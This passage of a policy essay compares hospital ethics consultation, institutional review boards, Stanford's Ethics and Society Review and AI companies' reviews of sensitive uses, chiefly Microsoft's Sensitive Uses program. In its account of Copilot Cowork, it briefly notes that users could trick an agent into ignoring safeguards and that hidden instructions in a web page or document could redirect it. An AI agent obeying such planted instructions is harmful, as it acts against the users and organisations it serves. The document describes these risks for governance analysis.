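Counting formal cases also misses families who give in because they expect to lose. Pope calls this the law's "shadow effect." At Baylor University Medical Center, the number of futility disputes rose from 14 in the year before the law to 36 in the 16 months after it, nearly doubling the monthly rate. Only five of the 36 went through the formal process, and in 29 the family promptly agreed to stop treatment. We can't tell from these figures whether the new procedure helped people to talk or physicians pressed harder once they had the law behind them.

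The 2023 amendments require hospitals to report each case to the state, which should have produced better evidence. Texas Health and Human Services' *Medical Ethics Committee Reporting* (2025) found no reports for the last four months of 2023, but this means little because hospitals have 180 days to file. Pope's blog post *Texas Advance Directives Act* (2026) finds that later reports also show almost no use of the process. He suggests that hospitals may be settling disputes informally, families may be giving in, clinicians may be giving in, or hospitals may not be reporting properly. The low count doesn't distinguish informal settlements, which would be a success, from families giving in, which might be an injustice.

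Details about the patients may also come late. Under *Tex. Health & Safety Code Section 166.054*, the state publishes totals by race, age and insurance status for a year with at least ten reports. If it receives fewer, it holds the figures for a later annual report. The threshold protects patients' identities, but Pope estimates 15 uses a year, so a small drop would delay the information outsiders need to check for bias.

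### Could hospitals share a committee?

Pope proposes to secure independence by drawing a committee from several institutions, so that no hospital controls the review of its own dispute. The four models in his 2009 article include a joint committee that serves several hospitals and a quasi-appellate committee that reviews an internal committee's decisions. He points to similar arrangements among the boards that review medical research. Shared committees would also have more varied members and more resources. They might especially help small hospitals, whose own consultants see too few cases to gain experience.

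The obstacles to a shared committee include the cost of organizing it, the loss of local knowledge, liability and the need to send confidential records outside the hospital. Pope thinks the largest is a lack of motivation, because the existing system suits hospitals and satisfies their regulators. Cooperation on less sensitive matters is easier. For example, the Center for Practical Bioethics' *Ethics Committee Consortium* offers its members webinars and workshops, which may improve their skills but cannot make them independent of their employers.

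A shared committee would not be fully neutral either. Physicians from neighboring hospitals have similar training and might go easy on one another, knowing that their own cases will come up next. Pope also mentions proposals to reserve a quarter of the seats for people who don't work at the hospital, or to include advocates for disabled and older people. Ontario resolves such disputes through an outside body, the Consent and Capacity Board. Pope notes that judicial review works there and in Britain, and that Australian courts have resolved two cases in eight and ten days, so outside review need not take as long as it did for Tinslee Lewis.

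### What does a committee owe people once it decides?

Pope (2014), in *The Growing Power of Healthcare Ethics Committees Heightens Due Process Concerns*, argues that a committee with more authority needs more accountability. The Texas record supports him if authority includes practical power as well as the formal right to give orders. If a committee's agreement removes the only thing that stopped the stronger party from acting, the committee is in effect making the decision, even if it calls itself advisory.

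Even an adviser whom people can safely ignore should tell those affected about the consultation, listen to them and disclose who employs her. If her advice decides the outcome, they also need enough notice and access to the records to prepare a case, someone to help them present it, and criteria they can argue about. The decision-makers should include people with no stake in the result, and they should give written reasons. Someone outside the institution should be able to review those reasons quickly, and any irreversible step should wait for that review. The institution should also publish the outcomes of its cases so that others can see whether one group keeps losing. Texas now provides most of these protections at the meeting itself, but it doesn't provide an independent committee or a review of the committee's decision.

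A company that reviews its customers' uses of AI would find it harder to be independent than a hospital does, because it earns money when it approves them. Making the review advisory would offer little protection, since managers could ignore the reviewers but the people affected would be bound by the managers' decision. The rural clinics can complain or try another supplier if the company turns them down, but if it approves their plan, a patient whose message the model ranks too low may never learn that a review took place. She is neither a customer nor an employee, so she has not consented to anything and has no obvious way to appeal. For a use that could seriously harm people like her, the company would need to have someone independent speak for them before it decides, publicly explain what it approved, and let them bring complaints to an outside reviewer who can suspend the use.

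## When is approval in advance better than case-by-case advice?

A university researcher would generally need approval from an institutional review board before studying how the message-sorting model works on the rural clinics' patients. The AI company could sell the clinics the same model as a service without that approval. The patients face similar risks either way, so if the board protects them in the study, they have some claim to similar protection when the company sells the model.

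### How an institutional review board works

Congress made these boards a condition of federal funding for research on people in 1974. It acted after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service observed Black men with syphilis for decades and did not offer them penicillin. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, the country now has about 2,300 boards, mostly at universities.

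The researcher submits a protocol that says whom she will recruit, what will happen to them, what could go wrong and how she will get their consent. One or two experienced board members may review a low-risk study, while the full board reviews a riskier one. The board can approve the protocol, return it with comments or refuse it. Refusals are rare, but she can't start without approval. Under the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on such research, the university's managers can't approve a study that the board has turned down. If she later changes the design, she has to go back to the board.

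The board is powerful, but its remit is limited. Federal rules tell boards to disregard the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). A board would therefore ask whether patients in the study might wait too long for a nurse, but not whether hundreds of other clinics might copy the system and lay off nurses.

### Delay and disagreement

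The clearest evidence on how review boards perform comes from studies that submitted the same protocol to many boards. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* describes a study of traumatic brain injury that only observed patients. Approval took from one day to nearly a year, and some boards did not agree that the study was observational. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* reports on one protocol submitted to 19 boards and another submitted to 16. The median time to a final vote was 38.5 days, with a range from 0 to 130. No board objected to either study, so the reviews delayed the research without stopping any of it, though the boards' comments may have improved the protocols.

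Some of the delay arises before a board sees the study. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes a quality improvement project at 14 sites. The boards took an average of 14 days to approve it, but the local investigators had taken 45 days to submit it, perhaps because the regulations were unclear and people interpreted them differently. The boards also disagreed about how much scrutiny it needed. Twelve used expedited review and two put it before a full meeting.

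Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, argues that such delays kill people who are waiting for new treatments. He cites a large study in which the median time from the first planning call to approval by a central board was 216 days. That figure probably includes time the sites spent on paperwork, as in Patel's project, so the board is probably not responsible for all of it. His example of a "Real-Time IRB" that cut turnaround from 63 days to 18.8 is more telling because it suggests that much of the wait is avoidable, though it doesn't show that the review itself is useless.

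Pearce's critic Min-Fu Tsan replies that a newer rule, which requires many federally funded multi-site studies to each use a single board, has removed the worst delays. Pearce cites later research that found the rule often moved the work elsewhere or added to it. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a literature review, concludes more cautiously that the burden is real but that the evidence is too limited to estimate its size.

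The same review reports that boards given identical protocols sometimes asked for conflicting revisions. One board might want a longer consent form and another a shorter one. Hospital ethics consultants also give different advice on the same case, so a company that chose prior approval to make its decisions more consistent might not get that result.

### Do the boards prevent harm?

Nobody knows how much harm institutional review boards prevent. GAO found that the two federal agencies responsible for them had never assessed how well the boards protect people. The agencies' inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, but they inspect few boards. One agency aims for three or four routine inspections a year, while the other averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure effectiveness. They consulted experts, who discussed several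 options, but the agencies adopted no new measures.

The University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem* explains that researchers have studied the burdens of review much more than its benefits because the harms a board prevents leave no record. Researchers have been able to run a few randomized trials of ethics consultation, though weak ones, because hospitals may treat patients without a consultation. They can't easily let a control group of scientists skip a review that the law requires, but they could compare lighter and stricter versions of it.

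The limited evidence on how carefully boards review research is not reassuring. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, investigators invented a medical device and submitted a protocol for it to three independent boards, which have no tie to the institutions doing the research. One approved it, and that board later closed. Three boards are too few to judge the rest, but the test shows that a board can have the power to refuse and be independent of the researcher, yet still fail to review a protocol carefully. Independent boards reviewed 48% of research on certain new drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012, and some policymakers worry that they have a financial reason to review as many studies as possible. *Flying Blind* (Shum, Hey and colleagues, 2024) examined boards' written procedures because earlier research suggested that many boards do not systematically assess a trial's scientific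 merit, which matters because a badly designed trial can put participants at risk without producing useful knowledge.

Defenders of the boards rely more on principle than on data. Pacific Standard's *The Function of—and Need for—Institutional Review Boards* concedes that the boards' benefits are hard to show, but questions whether researchers should decide when their own work deserves an exception. A critical book excerpted on the blog Astral Codex Ten accepts that this was once a noble aim, but argues that the boards now exaggerate the hazards of low-risk research and use consent forms to protect their institutions from lawsuits. Both could be right, since a board may misjudge the risks of a project that the researcher is also poorly placed to judge.

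The ethicist Alex John London offers a different defense in *A Non-Paternalistic Model of Research Ethics and Oversight* (2021). As Carnegie Mellon University summarizes it, review in advance helps make the institutions of science justifiable to the public on "basic liberal, political grounds." On this view, the boards protect people from their own bad choices and also give everyone some assurance about how researchers will use volunteers. That would be a reason to keep the boards even if they rarely stopped a dangerous study, but only if they do what the public believes they do.

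### Stanford's review of AI research

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review to cover the harms to society that institutional review boards leave out. Researchers who win a grant from the university's main AI institute cannot receive the money until they complete the review. Bernstein and colleagues, who designed it, wanted it to be mandatory because voluntary checklists and drop-in sessions reach only people who already care enough to use them. Consultation that happens only on request also misses people who don't care enough to ask.

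Applicants write a short statement about the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how their design will reduce those risks. At least two faculty panelists read each statement and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying projects and asks their researchers to respond, sometimes more than once. As a last resort, it can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

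In the first year, the panel considered 41 proposals and asked for a response on 16, including all six large grants. It eventually supported all 41. In a survey of the lead researchers on the 35 smaller grants, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. But only 23 of the 35 replied, and a few said they had applied partly because of the review. Researchers who hope for another grant from the same institute also have a reason to answer favorably. The survey can't show whether the projects became less harmful.

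Two of the projects show how much the conditions can vary in strength. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel worried that schools might use them to replace teachers. The team committed to designing its systems for classrooms with a teacher present. Another team was developing a sensor to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. After a discussion, the researchers promised to explain the privacy protections in every paper they published on the sensor. The panel thought this appropriate to the level of risk, but an employer who wanted to identify stressed workers could ignore the papers.

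Stanford HAI (2024) reports that the panel had by then reviewed over 160 proposals, accounting for more than $67 million in research funds. Stanford University (2023) says that several major technology companies were using the process as a model. The panel's members also came to think that judging a technology in the setting where people will use it is more productive than judging it in the abstract. That supports reviewing particular uses, because the eventual setting is often a guess when a researcher applies for a grant.

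### Release committees and ethics boards in companies

The largest AI companies already require something like prior approval for whole models. Their published frontier safety frameworks link a model's dangerous capabilities to the safeguards it needs. Staff test a new model, and a committee or senior executives then judge whether the safeguards are good enough for release. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the company's leadership decides. University managers, by contrast, cannot overrule a review board. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a stricter option, a "building code" for AI, under which companies could not sell a system until an outside authority had approved it.

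A release committee can require a safeguard that applies to every customer, but it can't examine the clinics' plan to sort messages if nobody had thought of that plan when the model was released.

Companies have also set up standing ethics boards with outside members, and two of these failed publicly. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-person external council to advise it on AI. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it. The council never met, because Google had chosen its members without first securing its employees' trust.

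Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had an advisory board that did useful work for several years. In 2019 the company followed its advice not to put face recognition on body cameras. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced it was developing such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and the company paused the project.

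Neither board could withhold approval, so their failures aren't evidence against boards that can. Axon's board had studied the question in advance and reached a clear answer, but when the company went ahead anyway, board members could only resign. The resignations had an effect, but a board can use that threat only once.

### The argument for judging by cases

The best-known modern defense of casuistry, the practice of reasoning from one case to another, came out of a national commission on research ethics. The 1974 law that required review boards also created this commission to work out principles for research on people. Albert Jonsen was a member, and Stephen Toulmin worked for it as a philosopher. They noticed that commissioners with very different religious and philosophical views usually agreed about particular kinds of research and disagreed mainly when they tried to explain why. In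 their 1988 book *The Abuse of Casuistry*, they argued that people are often more certain about cases than about the principles that supposedly justify their judgments.

For the clinics, a casuist might start with a clearly acceptable case, such as software that lists appointment requests by date, and a clearly unacceptable one, such as a chatbot that tells a patient with chest pain to stay at home without any clinician seeing the message. The clinics' plan falls between the two, because a nurse reads every message but the model affects how soon she reads it. The plan is closer to the appointment software if she always finishes the list by nine in the morning, and closer to the chatbot if the last messages wait until evening. The reviewers can record that they decided the case on waiting time, so that the next clinic that asks will know what matters.

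Over time, such precedents can cover situations that nobody could have listed in advance. But a bad early decision can mislead everyone who follows it. And if each new exception only has to resemble the last one, a company may end up allowing something it would have refused at the start. Casuistry's bad reputation dates largely from the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal mocked Jesuit casuists for finding an excuse for almost anything. Jonsen and Toulmin thought he had exposed an abuse of the method, not a flaw in it.

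An AI company would be prone to the same abuse, because its sales staff have an incentive to cite the most permissive precedent. Reviewers could guard against this by comparing each request with the original clear cases as well as the latest exception, and by withdrawing a precedent if the approved use turns out badly.

### The argument for rules and prior approval

Clear rules let a customer know whether its plan is allowed before it spends money. The clinics would rather hear "no" before they redesign the morning shift than after. Under clear rules, a small clinic should also get the same answer as a hospital chain that spends a hundred times as much. The record of institutional review boards suggests that prior approval doesn't ensure this consistency by itself, since dozens of boards can apply similar regulations and reach different conclusions. A company with a single board and published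 criteria would probably be more consistent, but a single consultation service that kept good records could be just as consistent.

Reviewers are more likely to resist pressure if their approval is required before launch. At that stage, a refusal costs the company a possible sale. Once the clinics have trained their staff and the company has counted the revenue, refusing means breaking a contract and perhaps disrupting care. Requiring approval also means that a deployment can't go ahead until a manager persuades someone to sign off, whereas a manager can ignore advice they dislike.

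That power can make reviewers too cautious. People blame a board for harm it allowed, but seldom for a benefit it delayed. Pearce illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a terrorist infects a review board's members with a fatal disease, and the possible cures are awaiting the board's approval. He expects the board would soon meet more than once a month. In the clinics' case, a slow decision might harm patients whose urgent messages sit unread under the present system.

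### Five conditions

Which form works better depends on the use under review.

| | Approval in advance is better if... | Case-by-case advice is better if... |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | One mistake could cause grave harm that nobody can undo | Mistakes do limited harm and the company can correct them |
| Foreseeability | Reviewers can describe the use and its main risks beforehand | The risks depend on details that emerge later |
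| Someone to raise the case | The people at risk don't know about the use or can't reach the reviewers | Someone involved can see the problem and safely ask for help |
| Speed | Waiting costs little | Delay itself does harm |
| Volume | One decision can cover many similar uses | Hard cases are few and unlike one another |

Severity should count most. The other conditions mostly affect how many mistakes a company makes, while severity determines whether it can learn from them without causing unacceptable harm. Volume is easy to misjudge because it depends on what the board approves. A board that approves a model once has in effect decided about millions of conversations, but a board that had to approve every customer separately would soon have a long backlog or approve requests with little scrutiny. Stanford's panel took about five years to review just over 160 proposals, and a large AI company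 might sign up that many business customers in a day.

Approval in advance would clearly be better than case-by-case advice if an AI company wanted to let customers download a model that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. Stanford HAI describes researchers who were developing such a model and realized that someone could use it to design poisons. This misuse is foreseeable, its victims would have no way to ask for a consultation beforehand, and nobody could recall the copies once customers had downloaded them. A month's delay would inconvenience some chemists, but a single decision would cover every download.

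Now suppose a history museum wants visitors to question a simulated propagandist from the 1930s, although the company's rules forbid hateful propaganda. The company probably didn't have museums in mind when it wrote that rule. The curator can explain the exhibit, a teacher can complain about it, and the museum can switch it off the same afternoon if it goes wrong. A reviewer could talk to the curator and suggest that the character answer questions about its methods but not write new slogans, and that a guide stay in the room. Review by a full board would add weeks of delay, when a school group may be coming next week, and would probably improve the decision very little.

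### Combining the two

The clinics' request fits partly in each column. A patient could die, and the patients can't raise the case themselves, which favors approval in advance. But the risk depends on details such as the nurse's schedule, and delay has drawbacks too, which favors case-by-case advice.

The company could combine the two forms by requiring sales staff to send a case for review whenever a customer wants a model to affect how soon patients receive care, and by withholding access for that purpose until the review is complete. The reviewers could still work much as hospital consultants do, by talking to the nurse and suggesting conditions, such as putting any message that mentions chest pain at the top of the list. The company would have to decide separately whether the reviewers could refuse the request or only advise. Microsoft's review of sensitive uses combines the two forms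 in a similar way.

AI research conferences do something similar with papers. Those that raise an ethical concern can be flagged for a check separate from ordinary peer review. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that organizers of one major conference, ICLR, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. At another, NeurIPS, ethics review in 2021 led to several conditional acceptances and one rejection. Checking only flagged papers takes much less work than a full ethics review of every submission, but by the time anyone flags a paper, the research has already been done.

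A required review can also lead people to seek advice voluntarily later, if only because they then know whom to ask. After their review, the researchers with the toxicity model consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and chose to return to Stanford's panel. According to The Stanford Daily, the panel has also received ad hoc requests to look at projects outside the grant process.

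Any list of triggers will miss some cases. A customer who has read the company's rule could describe its plan as "organizing the inbox" and never mention that the order of messages affects care. A salesperson or engineer who notices the discrepancy would need a way to request a review that the list doesn't require.

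## How does Microsoft review sensitive uses of AI?

A Microsoft salesperson or engineer who notices a worrying use of AI can report it to the company's Sensitive Uses program. Of the processes AI companies have publicly documented, this is the closest to hospital ethics consultation. An employee brings a case, and reviewers gather the facts, compare the case with earlier ones, and advise the people responsible on whether and how to go ahead. The main difference is that Microsoft requires a review whenever a case meets one of three criteria.

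### The three triggers

According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a review is necessary if the foreseeable use or misuse of an AI system could:

- have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities,
- cause significant physical or psychological injury, or
- restrict people's human rights.

Microsoft's example of the first is a system that "prioritize[s] access to healthcare services," which is almost exactly what the rural clinics want.

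Microsoft's training module *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* gives an older version of the criteria. Its first trigger covers only uses that might directly lead to the denial of a service such as housing, credit or health care. Under it, the clinics could have argued that their model denies nobody care, because the nurse eventually reads every message, but the trigger for risk of harm would probably still have applied.

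Hospital consultations usually start because someone is unsure or people disagree. Microsoft's triggers depend on what could go wrong, so a case qualifies even if the customer, the sales team and the engineers all approve of it. That suits AI deployment, where the people at risk rarely take part in the discussion. But an employee still has to recognize that a trigger applies, and some hard cases might not meet any of them. The museum's simulated propagandist, for example, could be a hard case without clearly threatening anyone's safety, opportunities or rights.

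### From an employee's report to a decision

The program began under Aether, a committee of experts from across Microsoft that advises its senior leaders on AI. The scientist Eric Horvitz and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, founded it in 2016. *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, explains that one of Aether's working groups proposed the criteria in 2017 and then reviewed cases. Microsoft created its Office of Responsible AI in 2019 and moved the program there, while Aether focused on advising about new problems.

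The training module describes the original structure, in which Aether still deliberated on the hardest cases. Its example is a law enforcement agency's request for a facial recognition system. The agency wanted to use it to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside.

An employee submitted all three through a central reporting tool, which sent them to the local Responsible AI Champ. Champs promote the company's AI rules in their part of the business and connect colleagues with the central reviewers.

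The Champ then investigated with the Office of Responsible AI, the sales team and the customer. This stage includes a guided assessment of how the system would affect individuals and society, and a search for earlier cases. If Microsoft has already given guidance on a similar one, the Champ may not need to involve the experts. That saves time, but it also gives the Champ a lot of influence, because a case that only seems similar might never reach the experts. Here the Champ and the other reviewers decided to escalate all three uses to Aether's Sensitive Uses Working Group.

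The working group decided each use separately. It would not support the use in traffic stops because it judged that neither the technology nor the conditions around it were mature enough to limit the harm from mistakes. A false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, and the module cites research showing that AI misidentifies women and minorities more often. For the two prison uses, Microsoft agreed to help develop a proof of concept, or trial version. People had to keep appropriate control over the system, and the agency and Microsoft had to exchange feedback. The agency also had to train its staff and come back to Microsoft before using the system for anything else.

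After a review, the Champ and the Office of Responsible AI advise the project team on how to reduce the risks. They may suggest technical changes, staff training or a narrower project, and they have sometimes advised a team not to proceed. In the original structure, the working group could also pass a case to the full Aether committee, which advised the senior leadership team. The executives decided novel, high-impact cases. According to Horvitz's website, they often received several options with the tradeoffs of each, as a hospital ethics consultant might set out the acceptable choices for a family.

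The police case is a good argument for judging uses one at a time. A blanket rule on selling facial recognition to the police would have either blocked all three uses or allowed all three. The working group could instead consider where the system would operate and what would happen when it made a mistake.

But the published account leaves a lot out. Microsoft first describes the traffic-stop use as checking drivers' identities and later as identifying "persons of interest." Comparing a driver with the photo on one license is a much narrower task than searching for a face in a list of suspects, so it matters which one the group rejected. The agency dropped the idea once Microsoft explained the problem, so the case doesn't show whether Microsoft would have refused a customer who insisted. And the module doesn't include the outcome of the prison trial.

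Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* describes what may be the same refusal. A California police department wanted to use real-time facial recognition on patrol through body and dashboard cameras, and Microsoft turned it down as "premature."

### Two products that Microsoft reviewed in 2026

The Office of Responsible AI now runs the reviews with product engineers and the teams that build systems for customers. A council of senior executives, led by Smith and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, oversees Microsoft's wider responsible AI work each quarter. Microsoft's current description of the Sensitive Uses program is less detailed than the training module and doesn't specify who makes the final decision when reviewers and a product team disagree.

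The 2026 report gives two examples of reviews of Microsoft's own products. One was of Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that can send emails, schedule meetings and do other tasks in a company's Microsoft 365 software. It qualified for review because it can take actions and not just answer questions. The reviewers worried about inaccurate work, harmful content and users who might trick the agent into ignoring its safeguards. They also worried that someone could hide instructions in a web page or document for the agent to follow.

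Cowork now asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original request. It can only use data the user could already open, and it refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in March 2026 and more widely in June.

Copilot Health answers health questions and can draw on a user's medical records and data from wearable devices. The reviewers and the product team identified two main risks, that the answers might not be based on credible sources and that the system might answer before it had enough information. For example, a user might ask about calf pain without mentioning a recent long flight, and the two together could be a sign of something serious. Microsoft designed the product to ask follow-up questions and favor credible sources, and more than 250 clinicians helped evaluate it. In May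 2026 the company released it to selected US adults.

These safeguards seem sensible, but it's hard to tell how much the reviews contributed. The product teams might have added most of them anyway, since customers wouldn't want an agent that sends emails without permission. Both cases concern a general product before its launch, so they resemble advance approval more than a hospital consultation about one patient, to which the police request is a closer match.

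### How many cases, and what happens to them?

Microsoft has processed more than 1,900 submissions to the program since 2019, including over 450, almost a quarter of the total, between July 2025 and June 2026. In the same 12 months, the company also handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features, which are a separate and more routine check before release.

More than 30% of the year's sensitive-use cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems. Nearly 30%, or roughly 130 cases, were systems that Microsoft developed for particular customers. About a fifth of those were in health care and life sciences, and a tenth were in financial services. These custom systems are the nearest equivalent to hospital cases, and the large hospitals in the volunteer data averaged more cases a year.

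That number is small for a company of Microsoft's size, probably because many customers build their own systems with its tools. Microsoft's terms of service and AI code of conduct still apply to these customers, but Microsoft employees may never learn what the customers are building. Someone would probably report the rural clinics' message-sorting system for review if the clinics hired Microsoft to develop it, but perhaps not if they bought access to a model and wrote the software themselves.

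In its account of the program, Microsoft doesn't report how many uses it refused, how often executives overrode the reviewers, how long a case took or what happened after deployment. It has acknowledged declining some projects and limiting others, but a few examples can't show how often it does either. Stanford's panel, by contrast, disclosed how many proposals it questioned and how many it supported.

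To judge the program, outsiders would need to know what conditions the reviewers set and whether customers kept to them. A refusal rate alone would not be enough, because a low rate could mean either that reviewers set good conditions for most projects or that they rarely stood up to the sales staff.

### The Israeli military's use of Azure

In 2025 Microsoft had to investigate how an existing customer, the Israel Ministry of Defense, was using its Azure cloud computing service. As Fortune reported, an Associated Press investigation found that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that an internal review and further work by an outside firm had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken the company's terms of service. Microsoft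 added that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers.

In August, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli intelligence unit, Unit 8200, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use*, the unit had its own segregated area of the service, and the system recorded millions of calls a day. Microsoft said its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had not known what kind of data the unit intended to store.

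If the report was right, the use clearly violated Microsoft's standard terms, which prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. The hard part was therefore finding out what the customer was doing.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) told employees on September 25 that the evidence supported parts of The Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions. The investigators reviewed only Microsoft's own business records, because the company does not open customers' content in this kind of investigation. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information that Microsoft could not access.

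A hospital consultant who doubts a physician's account can read the patient's chart. Microsoft has promised its customers privacy, so it can't check their claims by reading their data. The promise is reasonable, since a bank or hospital would hesitate to store its records with a company that might read them after a complaint. But it means Microsoft may have to rely on outsiders to discover a forbidden use. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, points out that Microsoft acted because of journalism and the legal review that followed, not because of criticism or whistleblowing by its staff.

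The decision didn't end the dispute. Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud* criticized the company for not disclosing which services it had suspended and which remained active. In December 2025, shareholders rejected a proposal for Microsoft to assess how well its human rights checks worked, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). In August 2026, protest organizers were still calling on the company to cut ties with the Israeli military, as KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reports.

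### When a use emerges after approval

Microsoft doesn't mention the Sensitive Uses program in its public statements on the dispute, so it's unclear whether the program reviewed the ministry's contracts. Its reviewers may have had no reason to look at the storage, because keeping recordings on a server doesn't require AI. Even careful reviewers could have approved cloud storage for a defense ministry before Microsoft signed the contracts, since the harm depended on what the customer stored there.

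Reviewers can require a customer to come back with any new use, as they did in the police case. That works if the customer is honest and notices that its plans have changed. Microsoft's earlier Responsible AI Standard, its internal rules for AI systems, also required teams to update their assessment of a system's impact every year and whenever they added an intended use, but a team can't assess a use it doesn't know about.

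The company could look for warning signs without reading a customer's data. The storage figures that supported The Guardian's report came from Microsoft's records, and an unusual increase might have prompted someone to ask the ministry about it. Still, Microsoft's earlier review had also examined internal documents and found no violation, so reviewers may learn little from business records until they know what to look for.

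In June 2026, Microsoft announced stricter human rights controls for its work with national security agencies (Davies and Abraham, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, The Guardian, 2026). According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company is strengthening its review of national security contracts before it signs them and giving staff more guidance on acceptable uses. It is also reconsidering how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, perhaps because secrecy rules could stop staff from reporting what a customer is doing.

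A better review before signing would help with foreseeable risks. Microsoft's plan to reexamine its policies when a project or the political situation changes is more relevant to uses that emerge later, although the summary doesn't say how often it will do so. Employees can also report concerns through a new channel called Trusted Technology Review.

A late refusal may also achieve little. The summary cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor. If so, Microsoft ended its own involvement but probably not the surveillance.

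### How close is this to hospital consultation?

The table compares the usual hospital practice with what Microsoft has published about its program.

| | Hospital ethics consultation | Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start it? | Patients, relatives and staff | Employees, who must report a case that meets a trigger |
| Who is heard? | Staff in most cases, patients and relatives less reliably | Product or sales teams, experts and sometimes the customer |
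| Is the result advisory? | Usually | Partly; reviewers give advice, but the company can block a use |
| Where is the record? | Usually in the patient's chart | In internal records, with a few published examples |

Microsoft once had something closer to request-based consultation. *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (Gupta, Ganapini et al., 2020) summarizes research by Jessica Cussins Newman on Ask-AETHER, a phone line that employees in any department could use to raise a concern about AI. The Aether committee wrote reports on these concerns for senior management. Some people doubted that the committee had much influence, because in 2019 Microsoft won a $10 billion contract to rebuild the US Defense Department's cloud system. Aether never published an objection, though it reportedly raised a policy concern at an executive retreat that year. Because Aether's advice was private, outsiders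 can't tell whether the executives ignored it or Aether mostly agreed with them.

Unlike VA's ethics consultants, the new Trusted Technology Review channel accepts anonymous reports. But it is meant for employees who believe a practice violates company policy, so it works more like a compliance check. Engineers also need somewhere to ask when they are unsure whether a use is right and don't want to accuse anyone.

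The people a system might harm have the least say in the review. Before Microsoft finished its Azure investigation, it gave the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the rules. Microsoft describes no similar conversation with the Palestinians whose calls the unit had reportedly stored. In the police case, the reviewers worked with the agency, but the module doesn't mention any drivers or prisoners. A hospital ethics consultation that left out the patient's side like this would fall short of the profession's standards.

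It is also unclear how much authority Microsoft's reviewers have. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) calls their work "hands-on counseling," while Horvitz's website refers to "potential gating" before deployment, meaning that a review can hold a system back. In the original structure, at least, executives made the final decision on the most difficult cases, and they also have to consider revenue.

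Microsoft has an advantage in using precedent because its reviewers can search more than 1,900 submissions, while most hospital services see too few cases to learn much from their own records. But customers can't search those submissions, so the rural clinics would have no way to find out whether Microsoft had already approved a similar plan elsewhere, or had required a nurse to read every message within the hour.

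## How do Anthropic, OpenAI and Google decide borderline uses?

If the rural clinics bought access to one of Anthropic's Claude models, they could at least look up a rule that covers their plan. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists "setting triage or waitlist priority" among its high-risk uses, which it allows on two main conditions. A qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must meaningfully review it before it takes effect, and the customer must tell the people affected that AI produced the recommendation.

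The clinics would apply this rule themselves, without needing Anthropic to approve the plan, but it doesn't quite settle their case. The model recommends an order for reading messages. To check that order properly, the nurse would have to read every message first, which would make the model unnecessary. If she only glances down the list, her review may not be meaningful. The policy exempts fixed rules that leave the model no judgment about the individual, so the clinics could instead have the model put any message containing "chest pain" at the top. But a patient who wrote about a tight feeling and a sore jaw, without using that phrase, would then have to wait.

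Anthropic's high-risk requirements used to be narrower under its *Usage policy update* (2025), applying only when a model's output reached consumers, so the clinics could have argued that they were exempt because their output went only to a nurse. The same update loosened a broad ban on political content after users told the company that the ban hindered civic education and policy research. Hospital ethics services are similarly supposed to use repeated cases to improve policy.

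An older version of the policy invited businesses to email Anthropic if they were unsure whether it permitted their plans. That was close to request-based consultation, since customers could ask before acting. The current policy instead gives that address for reporting inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs. A large customer can presumably still ask its account manager, but a few rural clinics may not have one.

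### Verified access

The security firm that wants working attack code to test its clients' defenses has a clearer path. Anthropic's policy allows this work if the system's owner has authorized it, but automatic safeguards block many such requests from ordinary accounts. Anthropic's three-tier *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets approved customers use the company's strongest models with looser safeguards.

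| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
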